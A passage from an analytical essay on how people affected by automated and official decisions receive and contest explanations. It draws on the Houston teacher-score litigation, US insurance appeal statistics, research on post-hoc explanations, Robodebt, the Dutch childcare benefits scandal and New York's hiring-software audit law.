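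The EU court treated indirect access as an extra protection for people whose direct access the law restricts. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Laila Medina, was more critical of Belgium. In *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-333/22* (2023), she considered direct access the rule and indirect access the exception. Belgium had made indirect access the rule for all police data, which she thought was incompatible with EU law. In her view, a regulator may stand in for someone when there is a good reason to keep a particular record from them, but a country can't send everyone to the regulator just because some records are sensitive.

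### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district evaluated many teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compares the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its software secret from both the teachers and the district, so the district could not have fully explained the scores to teachers.

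SAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the score was. A teacher whose pupils progressed 3.3 points less than average, with a standard error of 1.5, would get −2.2. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district told several teachers that it planned to dismiss them because of low scores, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

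In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a suit brought by the teachers' union and nine teachers, the federal judge Stephen Smith considered whether the teachers could check their scores. The district gave each teacher a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to her, with the share of their teaching she was responsible for. It admitted that teachers could not reproduce their scores from this information.

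The teachers' expert had much more access to the computer code than a teacher would have, but couldn't reproduce the scores either. Smith doesn't list exactly what the expert saw, but it evidently wasn't enough. The expert testified that nobody could challenge the scores without SAS's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. The district had never checked the scores itself or hired anyone else to do so.

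Even with complete information about herself, a teacher couldn't have checked her score without the data behind all the others. Smith compared the system to a house of cards. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct a single score without paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's.

### Why the claim survived

The district asked Smith to dismiss the whole case without a trial. He dismissed the claims that the scores were irrational or too vague, and that using them to adjust teachers' other ratings denied the teachers equal protection. One of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising pupils' test results, and the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. But Smith let the due process claim continue.

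A teacher facing dismissal has a right to know the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. Smith relied on an earlier case in which a laboratory found traces of cocaine in two air traffic controllers' urine. The controllers lost their jobs, and the samples had been destroyed by the time they wanted their own tests. They knew how the laboratory worked and had been able to question its director, but the appeal court held that they should have had a chance to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are well established and value-added scores are controversial.

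The scores could therefore be accurate enough for the policy to be rational, while each teacher still had a claim to check her own. She wouldn't need to understand the statistics, because she could choose an expert to test the score on her behalf, just as the controllers could have sent their samples to another laboratory. An auditor the district chose would be a less obvious substitute, since Smith's standard was whether teachers could test the scores on their own behalf.

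Smith ruled that the district wasn't entitled to win without a trial, but didn't decide whether it had violated the Constitution. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement effectively ended the use of these scores to dismiss teachers in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Secrets for sale

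The district argued that the teachers' rights didn't entitle them to put SAS out of business by publishing its secrets. Smith agreed, but replied that the district still couldn't violate the teachers' rights to protect those secrets. He wrote that if a public body bases serious decisions on algorithms too secret to allow due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

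So a decision-maker can sometimes stop using a secret system instead of disclosing the trade secret to the affected person or someone else. This seems particularly fair when a public body chose to buy the system, because the teachers had no say in the contract and would otherwise bear the consequences. It is less attractive if the system is much better than the alternatives. A school that relies on a head teacher's impressions may dismiss just as many good teachers, and those impressions may be hard to check too.

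Another possibility is to show the secret to the affected person on condition that she keeps it confidential. EU law already allows something similar when companies sue each other over stolen trade secrets. A court may limit who sees the documents, but it must give access to at least one person from each side and their lawyers. A phone customer is usually much less of a commercial threat than a rival company.

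This could work for one customer in one lawsuit, but hardly for everyone with a credit score. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA holds records on 67.9 million people. A formula shown to even a small fraction of them would not stay secret, but a regulator could keep it confidential. That is a good argument for sending the full formula to the regulator, but not for withholding the main reasons for a customer's own score, which reveal much less.

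Companies may also exaggerate how much secrecy they need. In April 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score that people can calculate themselves from twelve published criteria. The old score could use more than 250 factors. The Wiesbaden court took the announcement into account when it found no good reason for refusing to explain the old score.

### What each of them could see

| Case | Who could check | What they could verify | What the affected person might notice |
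|---|---|---|---|
| CK | A regulator or court with the agency's secrets | Whether the secrecy is justified and, if they run the formula, whether the score is right | That she was refused despite a very good score |
| BA | The police-data regulator, then a judge | Whether the police may keep the records and withhold them | That he wasn't at one of the demonstrations |
| Houston | The teachers' expert, with part of the code | Weaknesses in the method, but not any teacher's score | That a pupil on her list had hardly attended her class |

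Of the people in the table, only the teacher received a list of the facts that she herself was best placed to check. She might remember that a pupil had moved away in October, while an expert with all of SAS's code would see only a name and a test result. But she couldn't find out whether removing that pupil would change her rating. An expert with full access to the code and everyone's data might have been able to tell her. A cryptographic proof could show that SAS had run the right program, but not that it had included the right pupils.

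The regulator in BA's case had the records and the power to correct them, but it apparently never asked him about them. It might have learned something by sending him the dates of the ten demonstrations, asking which ones he had attended, and looking harder at the rest. The security authority had already told him how many there were and roughly when they took place, so the dates would often have revealed little more, unless one of them would have identified an informant.

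## What affected people do with the explanations they receive

Much of the case for sending explanations to experts depends on the claim that affected people can't understand them or won't act on them. One way to test this claim is to look at how often people contest decisions. US health insurance has good figures on this, although they don't separate automated decisions from human ones.

### Three appeals in a thousand

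Many Americans who don't get health insurance from an employer or the government buy it through HealthCare.gov, a federal website. According to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), a report by the health policy organisation KFF, insurers on the site refused to pay about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, or 19% of the total. People appealed against at least 262,982 of these refusals, about three in every thousand. KFF calculates that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed decisions, though its published totals give 63%. People who lose an appeal can sometimes go to an independent reviewer, but did so in only about 4% of cases.

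A low appeal rate, even three in a thousand, isn't a problem in itself. If the 600 claimants whose payments the council wrongly stopped all appealed and the other 9,400 didn't, appeals would be working as they should, yet the rate would be only 6%. Patients also have no reason to appeal many insurance refusals. A quarter of the reasons that insurers recorded were administrative, such as a clinic sending the same bill twice. If the clinic files a new claim and gets paid, the original still counts as refused.

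The most common reason insurers reported to the government for refusals was "other", at 36%, though the patient's own letter may be more specific. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40% of people thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. Among people with marketplace plans, 34% knew about the right. Some people may therefore not appeal because they don't know they can, rather than because they decided against it.

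### When most appeals succeed

Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Of these refusals, 11.5% were appealed, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the appeals at least partly succeeded.

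Fewer than four in five refusals may have been wrong, because people presumably appeal when they have a good chance of winning, and KFF points out that some of the original requests may just have lacked the right documents. About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. If people had appealed those and insurers had reversed only one in ten, another 360,000 requests would have been approved, nearly as many as the 380,000 that were approved on appeal.

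People don't seem to appeal most often when they are most likely to succeed. In traditional, government-run Medicare, people appealed 19.6% of refusals of ambulance transport in 2022, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. For equipment such as artificial legs, they appealed only 1.5% of refusals, but 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. Perhaps hardly anyone knew how good their chances were, or only people with very strong cases bothered. Who files the appeal also matters, since a doctor's office may find it much easier than a patient does, but KFF doesn't give separate figures for the two.

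### Reasons for refusing credit

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A typical notice might mention her income, her debts and how long she has had her job. The Act doesn't entitle her to appeal, so there is no appeal rate to compare with the insurers'. She can correct her credit record, or sue if she suspects discrimination, but often she can only use the reasons to plan her next application.

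In 2022 and 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance saying that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for denying credit. They couldn't tick the nearest reason on the government's sample form if it wasn't the real one. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires specific reasons, but lenders no longer have the bureau's guidance on how that requirement applies to algorithms.

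A wrong reason can be worse for a rejected applicant than no reason. If the notice cites her income when the algorithm marked her down for where she shops, she may spend a year raising her income and then be rejected again.

### Showing that a decision is wrong

Knowing how to get a loan next time is different from showing that the bank should have granted this one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanations of machine-learning systems do little to help with the second task. They compare what a bank does with two standards that the bank itself accepts:

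- The decision fits the truth if the bank lends to someone who will in fact repay.
- The decision fits the evidence if the bank lends whenever the probability of repayment, given the customer's real circumstances, is above the bank's chosen threshold. In symbols, it lends if p(x) > τ.
- What the bank actually does is apply the threshold to its model's estimate, using the facts in its records. It lends if p̂(x̃) > τ.

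The actual decision can therefore be wrong because the model's estimate p̂ is inaccurate or because the recorded facts x̃ are false. Even if both are correct, a customer who seemed likely to default might have repaid.

Suppose a customer learns from an explanation that the bank would have lent her €12,000, but not the €10,000 she asked for. If a larger loan is never safer than a smaller one, the bank must be wrong about one of the two amounts, but its mistake may be approving the €12,000 rather than refusing the €10,000. Freiesleben and colleagues show that common explanation methods, even when people combine them with sensible intuitions like this one, establish only that there is an error somewhere near the person's case.

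They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade the bank to reverse its decision:

- a false fact in its records that changes the result once someone corrects it
- a fact the system ignored that would overturn the decision
- other models, as well supported as the bank's, that disagree about this customer

The housing claimant can show that a record is false, and a student flagged by cheating-detection software might have dated drafts of her essay, which the software never processed. Neither could train rival models, but an auditor with the right data could.

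Experiments that test only decision-makers can easily miss what affected people know. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes how 48 people recruited online made parole decisions unaided, with an AI system's help, and with its help plus an explanation of its fairness. The researchers simulated the explanations, some of which indicated much more bias than others. The reported improvement in fairness is an encouraging sign of what lay people can do with an explanation, but none of the participants was the prisoner seeking parole, who might have known that the file was wrong.

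Legal experts can also struggle with explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several computer-generated explanations of a bank's loan decision. Some showed how much each factor contributed, while others gave rules for the decision or described similar applicants who would have got a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers couldn't say that any one method complied with the GDPR.

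The study was very small and used an imaginary loan. But the explanations were meant for an average bank customer. If specialists in AI and law find them difficult, a customer's confusion is poor evidence that the bank should explain its decision to her lawyer instead, because she may just need a better explanation. According to State and colleagues, a survey of the field found that researchers had tested only about a fifth of explanation methods on users.

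### Explanations from an interested party

State and colleagues assumed that their imaginary bank was honest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that we can't rely on honesty when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it want different things. For example, a bank that has refused someone a loan would rather she had no grounds for complaint, whereas a company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it.

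If a bank's model is too complicated to read, the bank can use a second program to explain each decision afterwards. Bordt and colleagues argue that there is generally no single true reason for such a model's decision, only different ways of summarising how the model responds to the facts. They applied four explanation methods to one model's decision about one person, described by 12 features. One method gave the first feature a large role, while another gave the ninth feature the largest. A bank could therefore choose between different explanations without lying.

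If one of those features were the customer's age and the other her savings, a bank worried about a discrimination claim could choose the method that emphasised her savings. It could also change the method's settings, the details of the model, or sometimes the group of people the method compares her with. She couldn't tell that the bank had done any of this.

Sending the explanation to an expert doesn't solve this. Bordt and colleagues think an examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually do better to test the decisions directly. Even checking for consistency can be very hard. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of users, who pool many decisions and their explanations. If the system uses many features, they may need an impractically large number of both, because an explanation of one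 customer's refusal applies only to people like her, and few people resemble her on, say, forty features.

*XAudit* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. In its experiments, explanations significantly reduced the average number of questions an auditor had to ask a system. However, it leaves incorrect explanations to future research, so the result applies mainly to audits of honest companies.

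The interests of decision-makers and affected people sometimes overlap. A bank benefits if a customer it refused follows its advice and becomes more likely to repay. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) develops a theory of explanations that serve the decision-maker without harming the people who act on them. Such explanations could be trustworthy enough for customers to plan with, but they offer much less to a customer who thinks the bank made a mistake.

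The argument about interested parties is also weaker when the explanation consists of facts that the recipient can check. The council has an interest in defending its decision, but a claimant who is told that a second adult lives with her can check whether that is true. Bordt and colleagues note that a decision-maker has a reason to explain truthfully only if it expects to keep dealing with the recipient. A claimant may get only one letter in her life, but advisers at a law centre might read hundreds, and a council that misled them would risk losing their trust.

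### Winning without understanding

Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people with little money or power contest official decisions. They spoke to 29 people near Chennai in India, mostly about applications for land deeds, and 15 people near Boston about subsidised housing. The participants included applicants, officials, lawyers and charity workers. Officials made these decisions without algorithms, but many of the obstacles to contesting them would be the same if algorithms had been used.

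One Boston applicant, an immigrant from El Salvador, was denied priority status and then won on appeal with a case manager's help. She told the researchers she still didn't understand why the housing authority had turned her down. She also said she wouldn't appeal again, because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to bother anybody.

This was a complete success if explanations are only for correcting errors, but a partial one on Vredenburgh's view. The applicant held the authority to account through someone else, but she learned nothing that would help her avoid the problem next time, even though her case manager could explain the decision.

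Other people never got far enough to need an explanation. Near Boston, the housing authority sent applicants letters by certified mail and generally gave them ten days to reply. One official, at her discretion, gave a few extra days to people whose address was a homeless shelter. One applicant followed up on her application for about ten years, then discovered that the authority had removed her from the list. Staff told her to reapply.

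Near Chennai, charity workers kept dated copies of applications and asked officials to sign them, so nobody could claim the applications had never arrived. The residents of one village said a local leader had pushed them down the list for housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. A clear statement of the eligibility rules wouldn't have helped them much. In another case, a woman whose husband had disappeared couldn't get a widow's card without a death certificate. Officials repeatedly refused her and others like her, but gave way once the women protested as a group and attracted media attention.

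Helpers also know which facts matter. A lawyer near Boston described clients who go to a hearing alone, apologise and promise that it won't happen again. The lawyer would instead explain that a client was in treatment and that a doctor would review her medication. The client knows these facts but doesn't know that they amount to a defence.

An advocate can matter even to someone who has no defence. The woman who had waited ten years also faced losing a housing voucher. She accepted that she had no legal case, but said that with an advocate she would at least have left with "my dignity and my self worth." She found it degrading to face the hearing alone, whereas defenders of the dignity view usually worry that a representative will take the affected person's place.

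People facing automated decisions seem to want help both understanding and contesting them. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, and the participants asked for both kinds of help.

### Appeals written by software

Some of this help may come from AI. KFF describes new tools that help patients and doctors appeal insurers' refusals, but reports no results for them.

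A tool's success rate wouldn't be very informative by itself. If 70% of appeals made with the tool succeeded, that would be about twice the average rate for marketplace plans, but below the average for Medicare Advantage. The tool's users might also have had stronger cases than other patients. A better test would offer the tool to a random half of the patients whose treatment an insurer refuses to cover, and compare how many in each half eventually get that treatment.

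Such a tool can support the patient or leave her with no understanding of the refusal. Suppose she photographs her letter and learns from the tool that the insurer wants proof that she tried a cheaper drug first. She enters whether she did, and the tool drafts an appeal using her answer. This supports her because she now understands the refusal. If the tool instead produces three pages of medical citations that she signs without reading, she is in much the same position as the applicant from El Salvador.

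Even then, the insurer has explained its decision to the patient, and she can read the letter whenever she likes. The software would replace the patient as the recipient if the insurer sent its reasons only to the software.

Claimants also take a risk when they sign a software-drafted housing appeal without reading it. If the draft contains a made-up date for a lodger's departure, the claimant may sign a false statement while trying to correct the council's mistake.

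### Why people don't contest decisions

A low appeal rate could mean that people don't want explanations, that they can't use them, or that they have no remedy worth pursuing. If people can't use explanations, that is a reason to delegate the task to a helper, but sending the explanation to an expert won't improve appeals that are slow and hopeless.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes between not knowing the reason for a decision, having an explanation you can't verify, and having evidence but nowhere to take it. It counts an appeal process with unrealistic standards as a failure, even if people are formally free to use it.

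Some evidence suggests that people do want explanations. Job seekers in the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues clearly preferred systems that offered them, and someone who pursues an application for ten years cares about it. The difficulties of the legal experts and the success of case managers suggest that many people can't use explanations without help. The evidence about remedies is mixed. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and the lowest success rate, 51%, as you would expect if people avoid appeals they are likely to lose. But the figures for ambulances and artificial legs suggest the opposite.

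A council could learn more by varying what it offers to randomly chosen claimants:

| What the council offers | If people don't want explanations | If they can't use them | If the remedy isn't worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller reasons on request | Few ask | Many ask, but few appeal | Many may ask, but few appeal |
| An adviser who explains the decision | Little change | Appeals rise | Little change |
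| A quick review, with payments continuing meanwhile | Little change | Little change | Appeals rise |

The adviser in this experiment should explain the decision but leave the paperwork to the claimant. Otherwise, appeals might rise only because they take less work. Software that drafts appeals without explaining anything would test the effect of reducing the work separately. If far more people appealed when it took only five minutes, the effort was probably the main obstacle.

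The council could still mistake fear for indifference when interpreting the experiment's results. Someone who thinks that asking questions will annoy the people who control her housing might turn down the reasons, the adviser and the review. To learn why she did, the council would need someone she trusts to ask her.

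## How well auditors and regulators have protected affected people

If many people never challenge decisions, even well-explained ones, overseers may have to find the mistakes instead. In Australia, the Netherlands and New York City, overseers missed serious faults or couldn't get anyone to fix them. These cases overrepresent failures, because a bad system that an ombudsman stops early doesn't cause a scandal. But later investigators recorded in unusual detail who had noticed each fault and what happened next.

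### Dividing by twenty-six

Australian welfare benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services. The tax office had a figure for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, the scheme divided the yearly figure equally among 26 fortnights and compared this average with what people had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove they hadn't under-reported. If they couldn't, it demanded money back.

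Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half, claiming benefit and correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme treats her as having hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefit. Under a simplified rule that cuts her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $400 a fortnight, the scheme calculates an overpayment of $300 a fortnight. The department then bills her for $3,900, although she owes nothing.

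Income averaging works only for people whose pay hardly changes. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that it works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The government nevertheless recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*.

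The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined the checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme. These included government lawyers, a tribunal, the privacy regulator and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal departments.

### What officials told the Ombudsman

In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law wouldn't support using averaged income in this way. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, and ministers approved it. By the end of 2016 critics were saying publicly that the scheme was inaccurate and possibly unlawful, and in January 2017 the Ombudsman began to investigate.

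Officials at Social Services then asked one of their lawyers whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort". She replied that it was, but warned that she was answering in general terms, without details of where the income figures came from or what period they covered. She later told investigators she vaguely remembered discussing the need to find a legal basis for it.

In February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging, old or new. Two of the department's lawyers thought this included the 2014 advice, but Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, approved a reply that contained only the 2017 advice.

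The Ombudsman's office nearly discovered that the 2014 advice had been left out. It had a 2015 ministerial briefing that mentioned Social Services' view that the scheme would need a change in the law, and it asked to see that advice. On 1 March, Social Services sent the 2014 advice and explained that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns. According to an earlier draft of that explanation, nobody was sure whether the scheme had changed or Social Services had misunderstood it in the first place. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by first leaving out the 2014 advice and then making claims she knew to be misleading.

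Human Services also tried to influence the investigation. When the Ombudsman's office sent it an outline of the planned report, one official told colleagues that they could "effectively co-write" the report, because the office was short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording. Another official wanted to remove problem areas, particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman announced that the debts were accurate, based on the information the department had when it made each decision. In the student's case, this means only that the department correctly divided $26,000 by 26 to get $1,000. Human Services, which had paused the scheme, resumed it. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the investigation "did more harm than good", because it let the scheme's supporters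 deflect criticism. The Ombudsman's office had drafted a passage about whether averaging was legal, but left it out.

The officials' deception explains only part of this failure. The Ombudsman had the 2014 advice nearly six weeks before publishing. The office could have demanded further documents by formal notice if it doubted the explanation that came with the advice. It needed little technical skill to check the method, which was simple division. It could have asked fifty recipients for their payslips and compared them with the averages.

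### One debt at a time

A welfare recipient and a tribunal member exposed the fault a month before the Ombudsman's report appeared. The department had demanded $7,452 from a woman who had no payslips for the period. She told the tribunal she hadn't worked for some of that time, and the department had gathered no evidence of its own. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal member, Terry Carney, decided that the department had to prove the debt and couldn't do so by averaging, which could at most justify asking her questions.

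Carney's reasoning applied to anyone whose debt rested on averaging alone, but the department treated it as a decision about one woman. One of its lawyers advised that the case involved no important legal or policy principle, so the department didn't appeal, followed the ruling in her case and kept averaging. When a similar decision arrived that month, another official worried that failing to contest it would "open up Pandora's box". By 19 April officials were compiling a list of ten decisions that had gone against the scheme.

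The appeal worked for her, but the student in the example would have learned nothing from it, because the tribunal didn't routinely publish decisions at this level and the department didn't tell other people about them.

The scheme stopped only after people challenged it in a higher court. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, with help from the public legal service Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government recalculated the debt as zero, which left the court with little reason to rule on averaging. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and that November the government conceded that her debt was invalid. Its own Solicitor-General had advised it in September that parts of the averaging process broke the law. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone more than two and a half years after Carney's decision, and later promised refunds.

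A decision-maker can therefore avoid a ruling on its system by giving each challenger what they want. Masterton benefited from learning that she owed nothing, but the other people affected still needed a ruling. Thousands of people eventually joined a class action. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved its settlement in 2021, he called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration".

The Royal Commission began its work in 2022 and could compel officials to give evidence. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. The commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which in March 2026 found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, and Mark Withnell, a Human Services official, had misled Social Services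 in 2015. There wasn't enough admissible evidence to prosecute either.

The student could have spotted the false income if the department had shown her its arithmetic, but even the most detailed letter about her debt would not have told her that a senior official had misled the Ombudsman. Investigators needed private emails and sworn testimony to establish that, and did so more than six years after averaging ended.

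### An ombudsman who was right

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and could reclaim it later. In 2014 it suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of hundreds of families who used the agency. It asked parents for more documents, often without telling them which ones were missing. Parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a missing receipt or a small unpaid contribution. Some families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros without knowing what they were supposed to have done.

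In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), a report on 232 of these families. Unlike the Australian Ombudsman that April, he was sharply critical. He found that the authority had been disproportionately harsh on the families, made unclear requests for evidence and taken far too long to handle their objections. He recommended an apology and redress.

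The Ombudsman's report didn't stop the harm because he could only make recommendations. The families began to receive compensation after a government advisory committee called for it in November 2019, more than two years after the report. The report also covered only one agency's customers, while the authority was making similar demands of many thousands of other parents.

The authority already had good reason to accept the criticism, because in March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, had written that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her managers didn't follow her advice, and the public learned of her advice only in 2020. Parents couldn't rely on the courts either, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that the law required it to reclaim the full amount.

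Others applied the pressure that the Ombudsman couldn't. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the childminding agency, represented many of the families, so she could see that the authority was treating them alike. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported on what had happened inside the authority. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers, who had to answer. When parents finally got their files in late 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages.

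A parliamentary committee published its findings as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Van Zutphen had described much of the injustice three years earlier, but ministers risked less by ignoring him than by ignoring parliament.

A regulator did find one fault that the parents would have struggled to see. The tax authority used a computer model to choose which benefit claims its staff should check, and the model took into account whether the applicant was Dutch. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory. A parent could know her own nationality and know that officials were checking her claim, but not that the two were connected. (The Eindhoven families came under suspicion through their childminding agency, so the model doesn't explain what happened to them.)

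### Hiring software in New York

Auditors can examine many decisions and find patterns that no single applicant sees. New York City tried to use this advantage in Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

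The auditor compares how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 allows low ratios but requires employers to publish their ratios, in the hope that applicants will avoid unfair employers.

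Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers software whose output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only the one that acknowledged relying on it heavily would need an audit.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes what happened when 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as though they were looking for jobs. They spent up to half an hour on each employer's website and its profiles on job sites:

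| | Employers searched | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. Some may not have used such software, some may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, and others may have hidden their audits. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether these employers complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One had chosen not to use its software for jobs in New York, so the law may have protected a few applicants without producing an audit.

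The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A company with a bad result has a reason to withhold it, since a rejected applicant could use the audit in a discrimination lawsuit. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

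### Calls that never arrived

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with made-up complaints about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

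A real applicant couldn't have discovered this. After hearing nothing about her complaint, she might conclude that the department was busy or that her complaint was weak. The Comptroller's staff could make many calls and then check where each one had gone.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. All 32 companies had published an audit, which is how the department knew about them. The review left out employers that had published nothing and so had given applicants even less information.

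The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to send complaints to the right place and to ask the city's technology office for help, which it had seldom done. It declined to find out why so few people complained, to set up a way to look for violations no one had reported, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. If most complaints go astray, a low number of them is very poor evidence that employers are obeying the law.

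### What could be repaired

A shortage of staff is the easiest of these problems to fix. By November 2026 the New York department had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect tougher enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions. More staff might also have helped in Australia, where Human Services expected the Ombudsman to accept its wording partly because the Ombudsman's office was in a hurry.

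But extra investigators won't achieve much if they rely on the organisation they are investigating to tell them what to look for. The New York department still needs to know which employers use hiring software. The city could require every large employer to declare what software it uses and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, to explain why. It could also keep all the audits in a single public register. An employer with no audit in the register would then at least have made a statement that someone could check. City & State (2026) reports that the city also relies on its own agencies to say which AI tools they use.

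Australia has tried to make its departments more reliable sources of information for overseers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, that powers to obtain information be strengthened, that communications be logged, and that departments' lawyers supervise their replies. The government told the anti-corruption commission that it had put these into practice by February 2026. These measures should make it harder to lose or withhold a document, but they protect less well against someone who is willing to lie, because a log can record a false explanation. Overseers also need evidence from outside the department, and the people affected often have it, as they did in this case with their payslips.

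Giving an ombudsman more power is harder to get right. If Van Zutphen could have ordered the tax authority to compensate the 232 families, they would probably have had their money sooner. But an ombudsman who can give orders has to work more like a court, and may become slower and more expensive to complain to. A more modest reform would require ministers to reply in public by a fixed date, saying which recommendations they reject and why. An ombudsman also has to use the powers it already has. The Royal Commission criticised the acting Australian Ombudsman for not taking any of the steps available to settle whether averaging was legal.

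Finally, an overseer can learn something important without the affected people ever hearing about it. Social Services sent the Ombudsman its 2017 legal advice on condition that the office keep it private and not mention it in any report. Legal privilege may justify keeping a lawyer's exact words secret, but it is a poor reason for not telling the people who were paying the debts that the government doubted the debts were legal.

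The Royal Commission proposed that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions and that officials bring them to the attention of senior staff. Both measures would help lawyers and managers, but a student who thinks she owes $3,900 doesn't read tribunal decisions. A rule could instead require the department to write to everyone whose debt depends on a method that a tribunal has rejected, using the addresses to which it sent the debt notices. The department would have to tell them about the ruling and suspend collection until it wins an appeal or recalculates the debt.

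## Who may demand an explanation for others without being asked

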